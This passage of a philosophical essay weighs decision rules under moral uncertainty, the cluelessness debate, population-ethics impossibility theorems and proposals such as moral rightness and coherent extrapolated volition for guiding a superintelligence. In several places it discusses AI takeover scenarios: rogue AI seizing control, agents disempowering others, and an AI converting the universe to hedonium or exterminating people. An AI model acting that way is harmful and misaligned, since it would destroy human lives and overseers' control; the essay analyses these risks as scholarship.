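| 10 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

If two views each count the other's use of resources as a harm with weight c, the best guarantee is (1 − c)/2. This is zero when c = 1, because V₁ = s₁ − s₂ and V₂ = s₂ − s₁ are then exactly opposed. If c is above 1, any use of the resources makes the outcome worse than extinction on at least one view.

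The example is pessimistic in assuming that no resources serve two views at once. Most moral outlooks overlap a good deal, and a world without agony or oppression would partly satisfy nearly all of them. A chooser should also not count three variants of one outlook as three views, since one use of resources may satisfy all three. The value of n should be the number of incompatible uses that the plausible views call for, but nobody knows that number.

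### Choosing without a guarantee or probabilities

A chooser who has no guarantee still has to pick a target. The best-known rule for choosing without probabilities is Abraham Wald's maximin, under which she picks the target whose lowest score across views is highest. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, traces the rule to the 1940s, when statistical decision theory was new. Under Leonard Savage's rule, minimax regret, she picks the target whose largest regret is smallest, where a target's regret on a given view is the best available score on that view minus the target's own score.

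Here are made-up scores for four targets on three views, which respectively value happiness, freedom and a wide variety of kinds of experience.

| Target | Happiness | Freedom | Variety | Lowest score | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Happy minds around every star | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Free human societies | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Half the stars for each of these | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
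| Many small experimental communities | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Maximin favours the experimental communities because their lowest score, 0.15, is higher than any other target's lowest score. But they aren't mostly-great on any of the three views. Minimax regret favours dividing the stars, which is mostly-great on two views but misses 95% of the feasible value on the third.

The two rules disagree here only because no target on the menu does well on variety. If the menu included a perfect target for each view, the best available score would always be 1, so regret would equal missed value and the two rules would make the same choice.

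Under minimax regret, adding a target can change which of the others the chooser picks, even if she has no intention of choosing the new one. Suppose we add a future full of strange alien minds that scores 0.9 on variety and 0 on the other two views. Dividing the stars then has a regret of 0.85 on variety, so she switches to the experimental communities.

Adding a view can do more damage. If we add to the original table the view that only paperclips count, along with a target that turns everything into paperclips, every target scores 0 on at least one view, so maximin no longer distinguishes between them. The four original targets each have a regret of 1 on the paperclip view, while the paperclip target's largest regret is 0.9, so minimax regret selects the paperclip target.

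The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls all rules for deciding without probabilities "terrible". He thinks this helps to explain why any minimally rational agent can always assign probabilities. The paperclip case supports him, since anyone who gave the paperclip view a one-in-a-billion chance would ignore it (expected-value methods, which work this way, have problems of their own). But even if we reject these rules, we still wouldn't know which probabilities to use. The rules also still need a common scale, which we lack, because they compare a score on one view with a score on another.

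### What nobody has thought of

So far the chooser has had a complete list of plausible views. Adding a view to the list can disqualify outcomes that cleared the bar on every earlier view, but it can't qualify new ones. A guarantee based on the known views is therefore provisional. If three known views already conflict, adding a fourth won't reconcile them, and the chooser can regain a guarantee only by lowering the bar, finding an outcome she had overlooked, or deciding that one of the three isn't plausible after all.

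A related argument about consequences has led to a lively debate. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, holds values fixed and asks whether somebody who cares about everyone affected, however distant, has reason to prefer one strategy to another. Many possible consequences have never occurred to us, and we can describe the others only coarsely. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers an enormous number of different worlds. DiGiovanni therefore represents our beliefs by a set P of probability functions instead of a single one, and compares strategies by this rule:

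A is better than B only if the expected value of A is higher than that of B on every p in P

Decision theorists call this the maximality rule. If A does better on some functions and B on others, the two strategies are incomparable. Mogensen (2019) had already argued in *Maximal cluelessness* that the rule is hard to reconcile with many of the priorities proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources.

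DiGiovanni's main example is work on AI control, meaning safeguards against AI systems that may have harmful goals. One set of guesses has this work lowering the chance of a permanent takeover by rogue AI by 2 percentage points, and raising the chance of a future permanently shaped by benevolent humans by 1 point and by malevolent humans by 0.1 points. The other 0.9 points go to futures worth 0. If rogue AI's future is worth 0.7, the benevolent humans' 2.0 and the malevolent humans' −0.2, the expected effect is

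−0.020 × 0.7 + 0.010 × 2.0 + 0.001 × (−0.2) = +0.0058

If the benevolent humans' future is worth only 0.2, the effect is −0.0122. DiGiovanni regards both 2.0 and 0.2 as reasonable values, because we don't know how carefully even well-meaning people would reflect before fixing their values for good. He says the ranges are guesses, and someone who thinks 0.2 is far too low for a benevolent future will not accept the change of sign. The probabilities are the same in both calculations, so the sign depends entirely on how good that future is. Someone certain of hitting the value target "a future shaped by benevolent humans" would still not know whether that future was worth 2.0 or 0.2.

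DiGiovanni thinks we have too little information to allow for the consequences we have missed. Suppose someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds realises that public sympathy might make it easier for a hostile AI to take over. On this view, she has little basis for deciding whether to expect her other unknown consequences to be worse than she thought, or by how much. The possibilities that occur to her are also a biased sample, since they depend on what interests her and whom she talks to.

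*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) condenses this into three premises. To prefer A to B on impartial grounds, we must expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could add up all the consequences, would assign A the higher expected value. We can't expect this if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Our understanding of the total consequences of our actions is always too coarse. Together, these premises imply that we have no impartial justification for preferring any action to any other.

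### Replies to the unawareness argument

DiGiovanni rejects the reply that unknown consequences cancel out because they are as likely to be good as bad. He argues that not knowing the direction of an effect is different from knowing that the good and bad possibilities balance. Learning of one new consequence also gives us some evidence about the rest, which would upset any exact balance. This seems right, although it doesn't show that the imbalance is large enough to reverse a decision.

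Another reply is that we face unknown consequences in everyday life and still manage to choose. DiGiovanni says a comparison is too coarse when its result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and he thinks judgments about what is best for the whole universe are far too coarse. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear when we can trust a best guess and when we must suspend judgment.

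Some philosophers reject incomparability because it seems to leave people open to exploitation. Someone who finds A and B incomparable might swap A for B, and later swap B for a slightly worse version of A. She would end up with something worse than what she started with, even though she had no reason to refuse either swap. According to DiGiovanni, this objection assumes that she should ignore her earlier choices when making each new one, which he finds less plausible than the premises of his own argument.

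In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum ran a competition for criticisms of the argument. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays and that the judges, including Mogensen and DiGiovanni, did not significantly change their minds. DiGiovanni was judging attacks on his own argument, so the verdict is weak evidence that the argument is sound, and the winning essays are more informative.

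First prize went to Elliott Thornley, who argued that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premises are true. Take a claim X about which we are so clueless that its probability could be anything from below 1% to above 99%. We can save 100 lives if X is true, save 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. Neither gamble beats the certain life on every probability function. But if we toss a fair coin to decide between the gambles, the expected number of lives saved is

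½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) = 50

whatever the probability p of X. The coin toss therefore beats the certain life on every function in the set. More generally, if an option isn't the best available on any function, some random mixture of the other options beats it on all of them. Thornley proposed avoiding such options and choosing one that is uniquely best on at least one function.

His argument refutes the claim that no impartial preference is ever justified, but it helps less with choosing a target. One judge pointed out that an action can be uniquely best on one function and terrible on another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best on one function, while another strongly favours leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development. Tossing a coin between two unsafe targets also improves only the expected result, so it cannot guarantee a good outcome.

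In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) objects to the maximality rule. If A is better than B on every function except one, the rule treats them as it would if the functions were evenly divided, so including one borderline function can change the verdict. He would instead treat the case for A over B as a matter of degree. One of his formulas takes the range of expected values for each option and divides the difference between the ranges' midpoints by the sum of their half-widths. With ranges of 2 to 18 for A and 0 to 8 for B, this gives (10 − 4)/(8 + 4) = 0.5 in favour of A.

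Jesse Clifton, another judge, found that a midpoint rule's verdict can flip when we add the same background consequences to both options. Vinding accepted this and gave an example with four probability functions.

| | Expected values on the four functions | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 to 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, −2 | −2 to 0 |
| A with background added | 0, −2, 0, 0 | −2 to 0 |
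| B with background added | −1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 to 1 |

A has the higher midpoint before the background is added and B has it afterwards, although the background adds the same amounts to both. Vinding replied that this might be reasonable, and that it can only happen where the maximality rule gives no ranking. It is still awkward for a choice between A and B to depend on events that neither affects. Vinding's objection to the abruptness of maximality is stronger than his case for the replacement he proposes.

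A pseudonymous essay, which shared second place with Vinding's, proposed an approach called bottom-up bracketing. We set aside each person for whom we can't say which option is better, and give weight only to the others. Aldred and Tremlett report that one judge doubted this would offer much guidance. A donation to prevent malaria seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we can't tell how these effects balance. Bottom-up bracketing would offer even less guidance to someone choosing a target for the whole future, because that choice would determine which people ever exist.

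*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* recommends beginning with the reasons for and against particular actions, without trying to estimate the welfare of the whole world. That is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to keep a promise, but someone choosing a value target for the long-run future can't leave global questions aside, because the choice is about the whole world.

### Why the lack of a guarantee does not make all targets equal

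In the earlier example of three views that share a stock of resources, one target gives each view a third, while another gives each a sixth and wastes the remaining half. Neither guarantees one half, but the first is better on all three views, so the chooser has a clear reason to prefer it, even without probabilities or a common scale.

When neither of two targets is better on every view, they can be incomparable rather than equally good. Suppose target A scores 0.6 on one view and 0.1 on another, while target B scores 0.1 and 0.6. If they were equally good, raising A's scores slightly, to 0.61 and 0.11, would make A better than B. But B would still score much higher on the second view, so neither target would be better on both views, and A and B are therefore incomparable.

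Targets that all fail to guarantee 0.5 can also differ in whether they guarantee a lower threshold. One may guarantee 0.3, while another risks an outcome worse than extinction.

When we can't compare options on impartial grounds, we can also choose between them on other grounds. DiGiovanni says his argument doesn't affect the rule against dishonesty or virtues such as compassion. One commenter on his summary argued that we should ignore the argument when we act, because our previous best guess still stands if the argument is unsound, and we lose nothing by following that guess if it is sound. This is persuasive only if impartial good is the only thing at stake. If the argument is sound and our best guess involves lying to people, following it breaks the rule against dishonesty for no impartial benefit that we can point to.

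A view that nobody has thought of could in principle reverse any comparison, even one on which every known view agrees. But an unknown view counts only if it is plausible, and it is hard to imagine a plausible view on which filling the galaxy with pointless agony is better than filling it with free and happy people, so the chooser can reject the galaxy of agony with some confidence. Choosing between the free and happy people and a galaxy of identical blissful minds is harder, because the views we already know disagree.

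## Impartial targets that state what is good

Someone who wants to be fair to everyone might aim for the greatest total welfare. An optimiser can't pursue that goal until somebody settles what welfare is, which beings have it and how to compare populations of different sizes. Philosophers disagree about all of this, and a powerful enough agent would create very different universes depending on how each question was settled.

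### Happiness machines

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three accounts of wellbeing. On hedonism, only good and bad conscious experiences matter. Objective-list accounts add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. On the third account, a life goes well if the person gets what she wants. These accounts have similar practical implications today because money, health and education usually improve a life on all three. Their implications diverge once a civilisation can design the beings whose welfare it promotes.

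A perfect hedonistic optimiser would find the physical process that yields the most pleasure per unit of energy and copy it everywhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a future full of "happiness machines" in constant bliss but with no meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective-list account, that future might lose almost everything of value. But if hedonism is true, a civilisation of friends, scholars and artists wastes resources that could have run happiness machines.

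An optimiser can satisfy preferences more easily by creating beings who want very little, a problem Yudkowsky discusses in *Morality as Fixed Computation*. If we thought a future was good whenever people wanted something and had it, we would be glad for a machine to make us crave something it could easily supply. We aren't, so this can't be how we judge futures. The designer could tell the machine to count only the preferences people have now, but then it would ignore the wishes of everyone born later.

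### Many poor lives or fewer good ones

Suppose we agree on how to measure the welfare w of each life, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of its members' welfare:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

A critical-level view first subtracts a fixed amount c from each life, so a life adds value only if its welfare is above c:

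V = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

In an invented example, the available resources can support either 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 or a trillion people with a welfare of 3. On the total view, the smaller population is worth 1,000 billion and the larger one 3,000 billion. On the critical-level view with c = 5, they are worth 950 billion and −2,000 billion. An optimiser that strictly follows the total view would therefore create the larger population, which is far worse than extinction on the critical-level view.

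Mixing the two populations doesn't produce a guarantee. To reach 0.5 on the total view, the chooser must spend at least a quarter of the resources on the poorer lives. Her score on the critical-level view is then at most 0.22.

She would do better if the same resources could support 200 billion people with a welfare of 10. That population scores 0.67 on the total view and is the best available on the critical-level view. But it wouldn't be safe if the right critical level were 8, because its score on that view would fall to 0.43. Whether a compromise population exists depends on what the resources can support and on the value of c, and we don't know either.

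The two views can also differ on whether it matters how experience is divided into lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention digital beings that run for a single task and then shut down. On the simplest total view, a thousand happy hours are worth the same whether they belong to one mind or to a thousand. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its total wellbeing exceeds the critical level, so a future of happy but very short lives could be worse than a future with no lives at all.

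### Which beings count

Ronen Bar proposes that AI should be a positive force for all sentient beings. *Moral Alignment*, a post that endorses his proposal, warns that an AI aligned with human values might ignore farmed animals, shrimp and insects because many people do. One commenter worried instead that an AI that followed his proposal might care so much about shrimp that it would eliminate humans. Another replied that killing people can't be good for *all* sentient beings. The first commenter answered that killing people could still raise total welfare, although it would violate a Pareto standard, under which nobody may end up worse off.

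Both readings of "all" have problems. If the target is total welfare, the result depends on how much each creature counts. If there are 10,000 small animals, such as shrimp, for every human, they outweigh us as soon as each counts for more than a ten-thousandth of a person. The optimiser also has no reason to keep humans or shrimp if some other kind of mind produces more welfare from the same matter. The Pareto standard, which forbids making any creature worse off, would protect us from this, but it would also forbid almost any intervention in nature. Saving a gazelle from a lion leaves the lion worse off, so animals would go on suffering much as they do now.

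The designer must also give the optimiser a test for sentience. If the test is too strict, the optimiser will treat vast numbers of digital minds as equipment. If it is too lax, the optimiser may fill galaxies with programs that feel nothing, since these could well take fewer resources to run than real minds.

Even a perfect test wouldn't settle the earlier question of what rights digital beings should have. An optimiser that maximises welfare would let people own digital beings, or give digital beings the vote, whenever that raised total welfare, even though some views condemn owning them and others condemn letting them vote. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that death may be bad in itself. If shutting down or heavily altering a digital mind kills it, an economy of contented digital minds could involve death on an enormous scale.

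### Arrhenius's impossibility theorems

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a series of theorems that limit how good any formula can be, even one that avoids the faults of both the total and the critical-level view. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, showed that any ranking of populations by welfare that meets three reasonable conditions implies at least one of three counterintuitive conclusions.

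Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, presents a simpler theorem from an unpublished book by Arrhenius. It shows that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy these four conditions, other things being equal:

- Quality: at least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
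- Dominance Addition: raising the welfare of everyone in a population and adding people with positive welfare doesn't make it worse.
- Inequality Aversion: take any well-off group and any two lower levels of welfare. If we add enough people at the lowest level, it would be at least as good for everyone in the combined population to have the middle level instead.
- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

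Comparing four worlds shows the conflict. World A is the excellent population that Quality describes. The last three columns give each world's value on three views, with totals in billions.

| World | Population | Total view | Average welfare | Critical level of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 billion people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 950 |
| B | 10 billion at 101 and 990 billion at 1 | 2,000 | 2 | −3,000 |
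| C | 1,000 billion at 2 | 2,000 | 2 | −3,000 |
| D | 1,000 billion at 3 | 3,000 | 3 | −2,000 |

By Dominance Addition, B is at least as good as A. By Inequality Aversion, C is at least as good as B (if 990 billion extra people aren't enough for this step, we can use a larger number). By Egalitarian Dominance, D is better than C. Therefore, D is better than A. But everyone in D has very low positive welfare, so Quality requires A to be at least as good as D, which is a contradiction.

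Each view in the table avoids the contradiction by violating one of the conditions. The total view violates Quality. It implies that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better, which Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The average and critical-level views violate Dominance Addition.

Critical-level views also imply what Eckersley, following Arrhenius, calls the Sadistic Conclusion. If c is 5, adding a thousand people with a welfare of 1 lowers the value of the world by 4,000, while adding one person in agony, with a welfare of −100, lowers it by only 105. On this view, it is therefore better to add the person in agony, even though the thousand others would all have lives worth living.

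### What the theorems leave open

The theorem shows that to get a complete ranking, we must give up at least one of the four conditions, but it doesn't show which. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), Arrhenius responds with a theorem that replaces the condition of avoiding that conclusion with a weaker one. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, Thomas gives shorter proofs and corrects an apparent problem with the sixth theorem, the one Arrhenius favours. Thomas also restates the results as "these conditions imply some variant of the Repugnant Conclusion", so someone who finds the conditions compelling can read the results as an argument for that variant.

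Arrhenius's more refined theorems also assume that a finite series of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare. Thornley, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, explains that someone who denies this can rank excellent lives above any number of poor ones and still satisfy all the conditions. He argues that he can repair the theorems, because our actions always carry some chance of producing different populations, and similar conflicts arise when we rank those gambles. A chooser who is certain to hit her target doesn't face those gambles, so the repair may not apply to her. She would still have to reject the simpler theorem's Inequality Aversion condition, because it implies that enough small gains to the badly off outweigh any loss to the best off.

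The philosopher Simon Knutsson rejects a different assumption, that one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering. A theory that denies this may be unable to meet all of Arrhenius's conditions, but Knutsson doesn't think a satisfactory theory has to.

The theorems don't rule out a guarantee, because they concern the ranking of all possible populations, while a guarantee requires only one feasible outcome that is good enough on every plausible view. In the earlier example, 200 billion people with a welfare of 10 did well on both the total view and a critical-level view, although those views rank A and D differently. The theorems do show that no formula respects all our intuitions about population, so a chooser can't avoid the disagreement by finding one.

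### Eckersley's case against fixed utility functions

A utility function gives every outcome a number and so ranks every pair of outcomes. Eckersley concludes that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have one. He thinks the same problem already affects hospitals that allocate treatment by quality-adjusted life-years, and rigid bureaucracies in general. Learning the function from human feedback doesn't solve the problem, because a learned ranking of every pair must also break at least one of the conditions.

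Eckersley proposes building uncertainty into the objective. One way is to let the system treat some pairs as incomparable, but a single incomparable pair isn't enough. Suppose a system accepts that B is at least as good as A, that C is at least as good as B and that D is better than C. Together these comparisons imply that D is better than A, so the system can't leave only A and D incomparable. He proves that in any cycle of this kind, the system must leave at least two of the required comparisons open.

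The other way is to assign probabilities to different rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four comparisons, so their probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1. At least one comparison must therefore have a probability of 25% or more of being violated. For a cycle of n comparisons, at least one must have a probability of 1/n or more.

These results are sound, but a utility function could still be correct if one of the four conditions is false and the function violates only that one. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to give up any of the conditions while people disagree so much about which to reject. That is a moral judgment about how to act under disagreement, and the theorems don't prove it. Incomparability may not solve every version of the problem either, since Arrhenius (*An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering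 Assumptions*, 1999) had already derived an impossibility while assuming less about how a ranking must behave.

A system that finds two options incomparable still needs a way to proceed. Eckersley suggests it could do nothing, ask for human supervision, choose at random or do research to break the tie, and he admits that none of these is ideal. Asking a supervisor works well in a hospital. For someone choosing the long-run future, doing nothing also leads to some outcome, and choosing at random, like drawing lots between views, does not guarantee a good one.

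Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose goals are open-ended and certain will nearly always try to disempower everyone else, while agents with uncertain goals will do this only to those who threaten a wide range of objectives. If he is right, uncertainty would make an agent less dangerous to people who disagree with it. But the conjecture is only about how the agent treats others, so it wouldn't guarantee a good future.

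### Love, loyalty and personal projects

Some critics object to impartiality itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) recounts a case that William Godwin published in 1793. A fire threatens a chambermaid and Archbishop Fénelon, who is about to write a book that will improve thousands of lives. Godwin says we should save the archbishop even if the chambermaid is our own wife or mother, because our relationship to her doesn't justify saving her instead.

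Bernard Williams seems to have thought that a man who even considers sacrificing his wife for impersonal justice has already made a moral mistake. He also argued that a theory giving our own projects no more weight than anyone else's destroys our integrity. Sophie Grace Chappell argues that love for particular people is a great good that makes no sense if we try to distribute it even-handedly.

Consequentialists reply that the impartial good can include all this. Peter Railton describes a sophisticated consequentialist who rarely thinks about the general good and lives much as other people do. Frank Jackson argues that even someone devoted to doing good should concentrate on a small group of people, which will involve close relationships with them. Susan Wolf and David Brink instead argue that impartial morality may be as demanding as the critics claim, but moral reasons aren't the only reasons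 we have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that most consequentialists meant their theory to be so easy to override.

This debate is mainly about how individuals should think and act, whereas a value target describes an outcome. An impartial target can rank a world of devoted parents very highly without requiring any parent to be impartial. But it will reliably do so only if it counts love as good in itself. A hedonistic optimiser would keep love only while nothing else produced pleasure more efficiently. Railton's and Jackson's replies don't help, because they depend on human limits. We do more good by caring for a few people because we know them best, but an all-powerful optimiser could help strangers just as effectively.

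A target that does count love can still give no weight to whom we love. Suppose the optimiser can replace everyone alive with the same number of strangers who are slightly happier and more loving. On the total view, this would be an improvement. A mother who wants her own son to live would lose what she cares about most, and it would not console her that another mother will love another son. Thomas Nagel accepts that everyone's good is equally important from the point of view of the universe, but he asks whether having our own lives to live also gives us reasons. If it does, the chooser has some reason to refuse the replacement.

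She could try to respect everyone's attachments equally. That would be impartial among people who have attachments, but it would favour existing people over happier people who could replace them. Many of us would welcome that bias. On the total view, though, it could lose most of the feasible value if it kept enough resources from minds that would use them more efficiently.

### Moral rightness and moral permissibility

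A chooser who can't say what is good could tell an AI to find out. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) discusses a proposal he calls moral rightness, under which an AI uses its superior intelligence to work out what is morally right and then does it. Unlike a target based on people's wishes, this one still works if those wishes turn out to be odious.

The word "right" doesn't give an AI a target until someone explains what it means. Bostrom thinks an AI with a general grasp of language might learn what we mean by it, and that this might be no harder than working out what people would want if they knew more. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Davis (2014) disputes that making a superintelligence behave ethically is especially difficult.

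If the machine succeeds, and the correct moral view requires the best outcome, the result will score 1 on that view. No target so far has come closer to a guarantee. But the chooser has to commit before she knows which view is correct, and the result may be terrible according to other views she finds plausible. The correct view also may not require the best outcome. If morality consists mainly of prohibitions, a machine that never lies or coerces anyone could act perfectly while the future remained far worse than it could have been.

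Bostrom considers what would happen if hedonistic consequentialism were true, so that the only right action was the one that produced the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might convert the accessible universe into hedonium, which is matter organised to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human brains aren't efficient at this, so we would probably all die.

He also considers a less demanding target, moral permissibility, under which the AI chooses whichever permissible action humanity would prefer on reflection. If morality imposes few constraints, this leaves much room for what people want. But if only the best action is permissible, the AI has no choice to make, and under hedonistic consequentialism we still die. Asking the AI to do whatever we have most reason to ask for may not help either, because some philosophers think we always have most reason to do what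 is morally best.

Bostrom would prefer to set aside the Milky Way for humans, animals and their descendants, and let the AI convert the other hundred billion or so galaxies to produce pleasure. The plan resembles the earlier example of a utopia in our solar system that leaves the other galaxies to a linear view, and it gives up only about one part in 10¹¹ of the available pleasure. He says someone can prefer this plan and still give morality great weight.

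Häggström disagrees in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). The other galaxies are the same under both plans, so he thinks we should compare only what happens in the Milky Way. The preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings where there could have been 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He says choosing the preserve would be far more immoral than anything anyone has done on Earth. He compares defending it as a small fraction of the universe to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He admits he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.

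A commenter on *Superintelligence 24* (KatjaGrace, 2015), a discussion of Bostrom's book, was shocked that anyone would deny us one galaxy after we had done so much good elsewhere. They added that in an infinite universe, our finite contribution might make no moral difference. Another commenter pointed out that no finite action would matter in that case, so the argument proves far too much.

Häggström is right that a maximising morality forbids the preserve, however small the fraction lost. An AI that followed one would never create the preserve, so the chooser would have to write it into the target. But a guarantee requires only a good enough score on each view, and the preserve easily achieves that for a hedonistic view and for one focused mainly on human civilisation. Like the earlier example, it fails when the galaxies given to one view would contain things that are bad according to another.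 For example, another commenter on *Superintelligence 24* mentions a view on which noble struggle is valuable and one on which preventing suffering matters most.

### No moral facts, or hostile ones

In case there are no moral facts for the machine to discover, Bostrom suggests telling it to fall back on what humanity would want on reflection, or to shut itself down. His version of moral permissibility also requires the machine to shut down if we are radically confused about what the instruction means, or if building it was impermissible.

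These precautions make the target safer but don't guarantee a good outcome. If there are no moral facts, the outcome is only as good as the fallback. If the fallback is a shutdown, the future will be whatever would have happened without the machine. The designers must also decide how confident the machine has to be that there are no moral facts before it switches to the fallback. If they require near-certainty, the machine will still act on its best guess about moral facts even when it calculates that there probably are none.

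There may also be moral facts that we would hate. Häggström imagines that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and that every sentient being experiences more suffering than pleasure. Evolution may have deluded the many of us who report being happy. The best achievable total of pleasure minus suffering would then be zero, in a universe without sentient life, so a machine designed to do what is right would try to exterminate everyone. Forethought considers a similar concern, that AIs given control might discover moral truths so alien that following them would be bad by current human values.

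Should we want a machine to follow such facts? One commenter on *Superintelligence 24* imagined a universe in which torturing people lets you levitate, and doubted that believers in objective morality would call torture good there. Not every law of the universe is a moral law, so if a machine reports that morality requires our extermination, we have good reason to suspect a mistake. Another commenter argued that moral norms override all others by definition, so we should care about them whatever they turn out to be.

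The suspicion is reasonable, but a Greek slave owner could have been just as suspicious of a machine that told him to free his slaves. If the chooser can veto moral conclusions she finds unacceptable, she can block the machine's errors, but she can also reject conclusions that would correct her own.

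## Impartial targets that defer to what everyone would want

A machine told to do what is morally right might do something that nobody alive wants. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the machine instead works out what each living person would want after learning more and thinking longer, and then acts on the wishes that enough of them share. Its designers don't have to define welfare or rank populations before they switch it on.

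According to Arbital, this target suits only designers who are extremely confident that they can give a superintelligence a very complicated goal. It says their first superintelligence should instead carry out a limited task that removes the immediate danger. Rival groups could agree beforehand to build one aimed at everyone's extrapolated wishes next.

### From what people ask for to what they would want

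The count gives every living human being equal weight. That covers infants, uncontacted tribes, and people in cryonic storage if anyone can revive them. It leaves out animals, the dead and future generations, although the machine will still protect animals if the people counted would want it to.

Yudkowsky explains extrapolation with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Anyone who hands him box A has obeyed him without helping him, since he would have asked for B if he had known. The machine applies four changes to a model of each person:

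- It adds knowledge, such as which box holds the diamond.
- It gives the person more time and ability to think, so that she might notice a simpler way to get what she wants.
- It brings her closer to the person she wishes she were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve isn't part of his volition.
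- It models people growing up together, because we form our values partly by arguing with and influencing one another.

The revised version on Arbital describes people changed so that they know everything the machine knows, think as fast as it does, and have perfect self-knowledge and better self-control.

Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolated wish can be unreliable. It has spread if the extrapolation could give several results, such as a 30% chance that a person named Fred will want a banana tomorrow. It is muddled if it contradicts itself, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he had none. It is distant if the present Fred would need years of education to accept it, or could never understand it at all.

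### Agreement and disagreement

The machine weighs how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity can lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky's original version also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. He thinks this would be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to encourage everyone to fill their lives with them.

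Where extrapolated people disagree, the machine mostly doesn't intervene. In an example on Arbital, nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips, but people would still like different pizza toppings. The machine should keep people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. Sometimes it has to choose, as when two people want juice and it can bring only one kind. It should look for a juice they both like. If there isn't one, it can choose something that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, and perhaps toss a coin to decide who gets their way.

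If people turn out to agree on nothing, the designers have probably defined extrapolation badly, according to Arbital. Yudkowsky wants an early-stage AI in this position to call a programmer or shut down safely, and never to guess.

He also expects that the machine may begin by replacing itself. The target is a starting procedure for asking people what procedure, constitution or other arrangement they would prefer. This is why he doesn't give each person her own wish. Separate wishes couldn't change the rules for how individuals affect one another, so any mistake the designers made in those rules would be permanent. A collective procedure could change the rules, and it could still hand decisions over to individuals.

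### Why the designers need not know what is good

This target doesn't state what is good, so it avoids the risk of stating it wrongly. If a moral argument would convince everyone who heard it with an open mind, the extrapolated people will accept it, even if nobody today has thought of it. The target could therefore handle views about value that are missing from the chooser's list. If we would predictably come to regret a rule, the machine changes it now.

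People who disagree about values may also agree on this target. Arbital compares them to two physicists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept a machine programmed with the other's estimate or with a figure in between, but both might accept one that weighs the evidence by the rules of probability.

Comparing moral disagreement to physicists' disagreement about the electron's mass is too favourable to the target. The electron has a mass whatever physicists believe, and experiments can correct their mistakes. Arbital concedes that people probably don't all have the same moral question in mind, so two people may still disagree after learning every fact and hearing every argument.

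Arbital also connects the target to a theory on which "right", when Alice says it, refers to what an idealised Alice would want. If the theory is correct, a machine that followed Alice's extrapolated wishes would do what is right in her sense, but one that acted only on the wishes she shares with everyone else might not. The main argument for using shared wishes is that it's fair and that people could agree to it.

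On other value views, success depends on what people would come to want. If hedonism is correct but people still prefer friendship and art to happiness machines after reflection, the AI will provide those instead. Yudkowsky also guesses that we would want only emergency help, so that humanity could do the rest itself. That may be wise, but the value of the future would then depend on what people did afterwards, so hitting the target would not guarantee a mostly-great future on any demanding view.

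### One person, several possible wishes

A person's extrapolated wishes may depend on accidents, such as her mood or the order in which she hears arguments. These can affect which arguments she trusts, and her early conclusions then affect how she judges later arguments.

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who would need years of teaching before he could say how to program an AI. Yudkowsky thinks different possible future Freds would probably write different programs, so he proposes that the AI estimate the whole range of results and act only where they mostly agree. It might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would accept some proposal, even if it couldn't predict any particular person's answer. This works well for questions such as whether to turn everyone into paperclips, but it doesn't help with whether a common-sense utopia is good enough,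 if thoughtful people could reach either answer.

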